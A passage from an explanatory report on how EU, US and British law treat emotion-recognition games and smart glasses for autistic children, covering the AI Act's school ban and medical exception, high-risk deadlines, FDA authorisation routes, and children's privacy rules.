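A therapist who sees children in her own clinic is outside the ban, because the clinic isn't an education institution and the child doesn't work there. The European Commission also considers medical practitioners who use emotion recognition during an examination to be outside it. To use emotion recognition in a school, she needs the medical exception. A CE-marked device that she uses to treat a particular child is about the clearest case for that exception. The Act itself exempts medical uses, but the CE mark requirement is the Commission's interpretation.

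Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a game is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. A game sold purely as entertainment doesn't become a medical device just because a therapist finds it useful. Certification requires the maker to evaluate clinical evidence, but a CE mark doesn't show that the recogniser is the part of the game that helps.

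### A family that uses the game at home

Families can use either kind of tool at home without breaking the ban, unless a school has required its use. The tool is still "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that are legal but must meet extra requirements, because Annex III lists emotion recognition.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give two examples that resemble these tools. One system tracks players' faces and posture to measure excitement or frustration and improve a game. The other, a smart watch that helps users recognise their own emotions, is high-risk even if only the user sees the result. The examples could change, since the draft was open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to the Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

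The family has few duties under the Act, because the rules for users don't apply to personal, non-professional activity. The maker must meet the high-risk requirements.

### High-risk duties and their dates

The European Union's high-risk rules for emotion recognition were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It left the ban on emotion recognition in schools in place.

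| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban in schools and workplaces |
| 2 August 2026 | Schools, therapists and other professional users must tell people that a system is reading their emotions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices |
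| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A certified device that recognises emotions can fall into both high-risk categories, so a cautious maker would prepare for the 2027 date.

The maker will have to assess risks, including those to children, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It will also have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and use training and test data that sufficiently represent the people the product is for. A company selling an expression game for autistic children could hardly rely on a recogniser trained and tested only on non-autistic adults. None of these duties requires the maker to show that children learn from the product.

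The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Makers of emotion recognition systems who can't rely on such standards need an independent body to assess their product, which could be expensive for a small company.

The high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A home game released in November 2027 and then left largely unchanged might never have to meet the rules.

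### The United States

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease or other condition. A company that advertises a game as a treatment for the social difficulties of autism is probably selling a device, but one that advertises it as practice in reading faces for any child probably isn't. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk health software, so borderline cases depend on the risk as well as the wording.

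Superpower Glass received the FDA's "breakthrough" status, which is for devices that could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. The status gives a company closer contact with the agency's reviewers and priority when it applies to sell the device. The FDA needs only a reasonable expectation that the device could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis, so the status doesn't mean that the device works.

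The evidence needed to sell a device depends on the regulatory route. A product similar to one already on the market can get clearance if the maker shows the two are substantially equivalent, which doesn't always require a clinical trial. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the maker can use the De Novo route, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

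EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), was authorised through the De Novo route in 2020. Its main trial randomly assigned 348 children to EndeavorRx or a different game. The EndeavorRx group improved more on a computerised attention test, but parents' ratings of symptoms improved about equally in both groups. Even full authorisation can be based on improvement in a skill close to the one trained, so a school would still need to check what the trial measured.

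### Britain

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, but a British company that sells a game in the EU must follow it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warned organisations in 2022 that emotion analysis technology was immature and could discriminate. Products with a medical purpose come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces.

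In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires schools to get a parent's written consent before using a child's biometric information, and the child can refuse. The law concerns systems that recognise who someone is, so it would cover a game that logs children in by their faces, but probably not one that only labels their expressions.

### Children's recordings

A recording of an identifiable child's face or voice is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain's version of the law has similar rules. A company needs a legal basis to process the recording even if the software deletes every frame immediately.

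The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, so data from reading a child's expression may not qualify. The European Commission notes that the AI Act defines biometric data more broadly. But information that a particular child is autistic is health data, which the GDPR specially protects, so a company selling to families will usually need a parent's explicit consent. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if a school offers no alternative to the game. An equivalent activity without a camera would make it easier to refuse.

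In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information, including video and voice recordings, from children under 13. Under rules revised in 2025, companies can't keep this information indefinitely, and they need separate consent before they give it to another company to train AI.

Processing video on the device reduces the privacy risk. If a tablet analyses each frame and keeps only the score, there are no stored videos to leak or sell. This is technically feasible, since the Superpower Glass recogniser ran on a phone. But nobody can later check the scores against the video, and developers get no recordings of autistic children to improve the software.

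Developers who want to reuse recordings for training should ask for permission separately, so that a family can refuse and still play. The limits are stricter in schools, where the European Commission states that data collected under the medical exception may not be used for any other purpose. This appears to rule out using it to train the next version of the product. The European Union's 2026 amendments widen a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary. Developers might rely on this to check whether a recogniser makes more mistakes with autistic children, but it isn't a general permission to train on their data.

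### People filmed by smart glasses

Glasses also film brothers, classmates and strangers. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which should cover a child wearing the glasses at home, but a company that receives the video isn't exempt. In the 2014 case *Ryneš*, the Court of Justice decided that the household exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public street. The same reasoning might apply to glasses worn in a park, although the camera in *Ryneš* was fixed.

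At school, the glasses would infer the emotions of classmates, who have no medical need for the device, and of teachers, who are at work. The European Commission's footnote on autism suggests it accepts this, since the glasses can't help a pupil understand other people's emotions without inferring them. Yet the Commission also lists emotion recognition on teachers and students as prohibited. Until a regulator or court resolves this conflict, a school would need a certified device and a documented medical reason, and would have to tell the people around the child what the glasses do. Glasses that only signal when a face is in view would avoid the ban, because they don't infer emotions.
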